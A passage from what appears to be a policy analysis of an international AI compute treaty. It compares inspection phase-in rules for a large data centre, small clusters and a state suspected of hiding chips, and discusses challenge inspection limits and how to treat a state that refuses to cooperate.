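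| Rule | Large data centre | Three small clusters | Suspected hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All duties from day 1 | Needed, since the site could pass the limit in 2.3 hours | Many inspectors for little gain | Secures only the declared chips |
| Phased by size | 10²⁶ operations possible by day 10 | Good fit | Allows until day 120 to move chips |
| Phased by intrusiveness | Good fit if physical checks come first | Good fit | Light checks would miss the hidden chips |
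| All duties from day 120 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations possible | 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations possible in total | 10²⁵ operations possible on the hidden chips |
| Chips off until inspectors arrive | Closes the gap at high cost | Stops useful work for little gain | No effect on the hidden chips |
| No new chips until monitoring runs | Little effect at first | Strong incentive if the state wants more chips | Strong incentive unless it can smuggle |
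| Inspection before joining | Good fit | Delays joining for little gain | Early look, but also early warning |

The large data centre is the most urgent case and probably the simplest. Its location is well known, and its owner has good reason to keep it running. Inspectors could visit before the state joins, count the chips and check that the operator has slowed the connections. If they cannot visit by then, the operator should switch the chips off or slow the connections on the first day of membership, because no practical inspection deadline is short enough. Checks on code can wait until the two sides have agreed how to protect it.

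A full set of duties on the first day would be wasteful for the state with small clusters. Each cluster would need about 234 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. But together they would need about 78 days if the state could link them without losing speed, so leaving them unmonitored indefinitely would be a mistake. The state could declare the clusters at once with serial numbers, promise not to link them, and accept a visit within two months. However, a cluster of 50 chips could pass the lower limit for further training of an existing system in about 23 days. If that limit matters as much as Scher and colleagues think, even this state would need an earlier visit or simple remote monitoring.

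A state suspected of hiding chips is the hardest case, and the one where a stricter timetable would help least. Immediate monitoring would stop it from adding declared chips to its secret stock, and withholding new chips might persuade it to declare the hidden ones. To find the hidden chips, inspectors would need intelligence about where to look and the power to go there. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If intelligence services had a list of 50 suspicious buildings, inspectors would need more than two years to visit them all, unless the Council agreed to raise the limit.

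The state might also refuse, as North Korea did when the IAEA asked to see its suspected waste stores. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Other members could then respond, for instance by stopping all chip deliveries, without first proving that the chips existed. But a state that had already trained the system it wanted might accept losing access to new chips.
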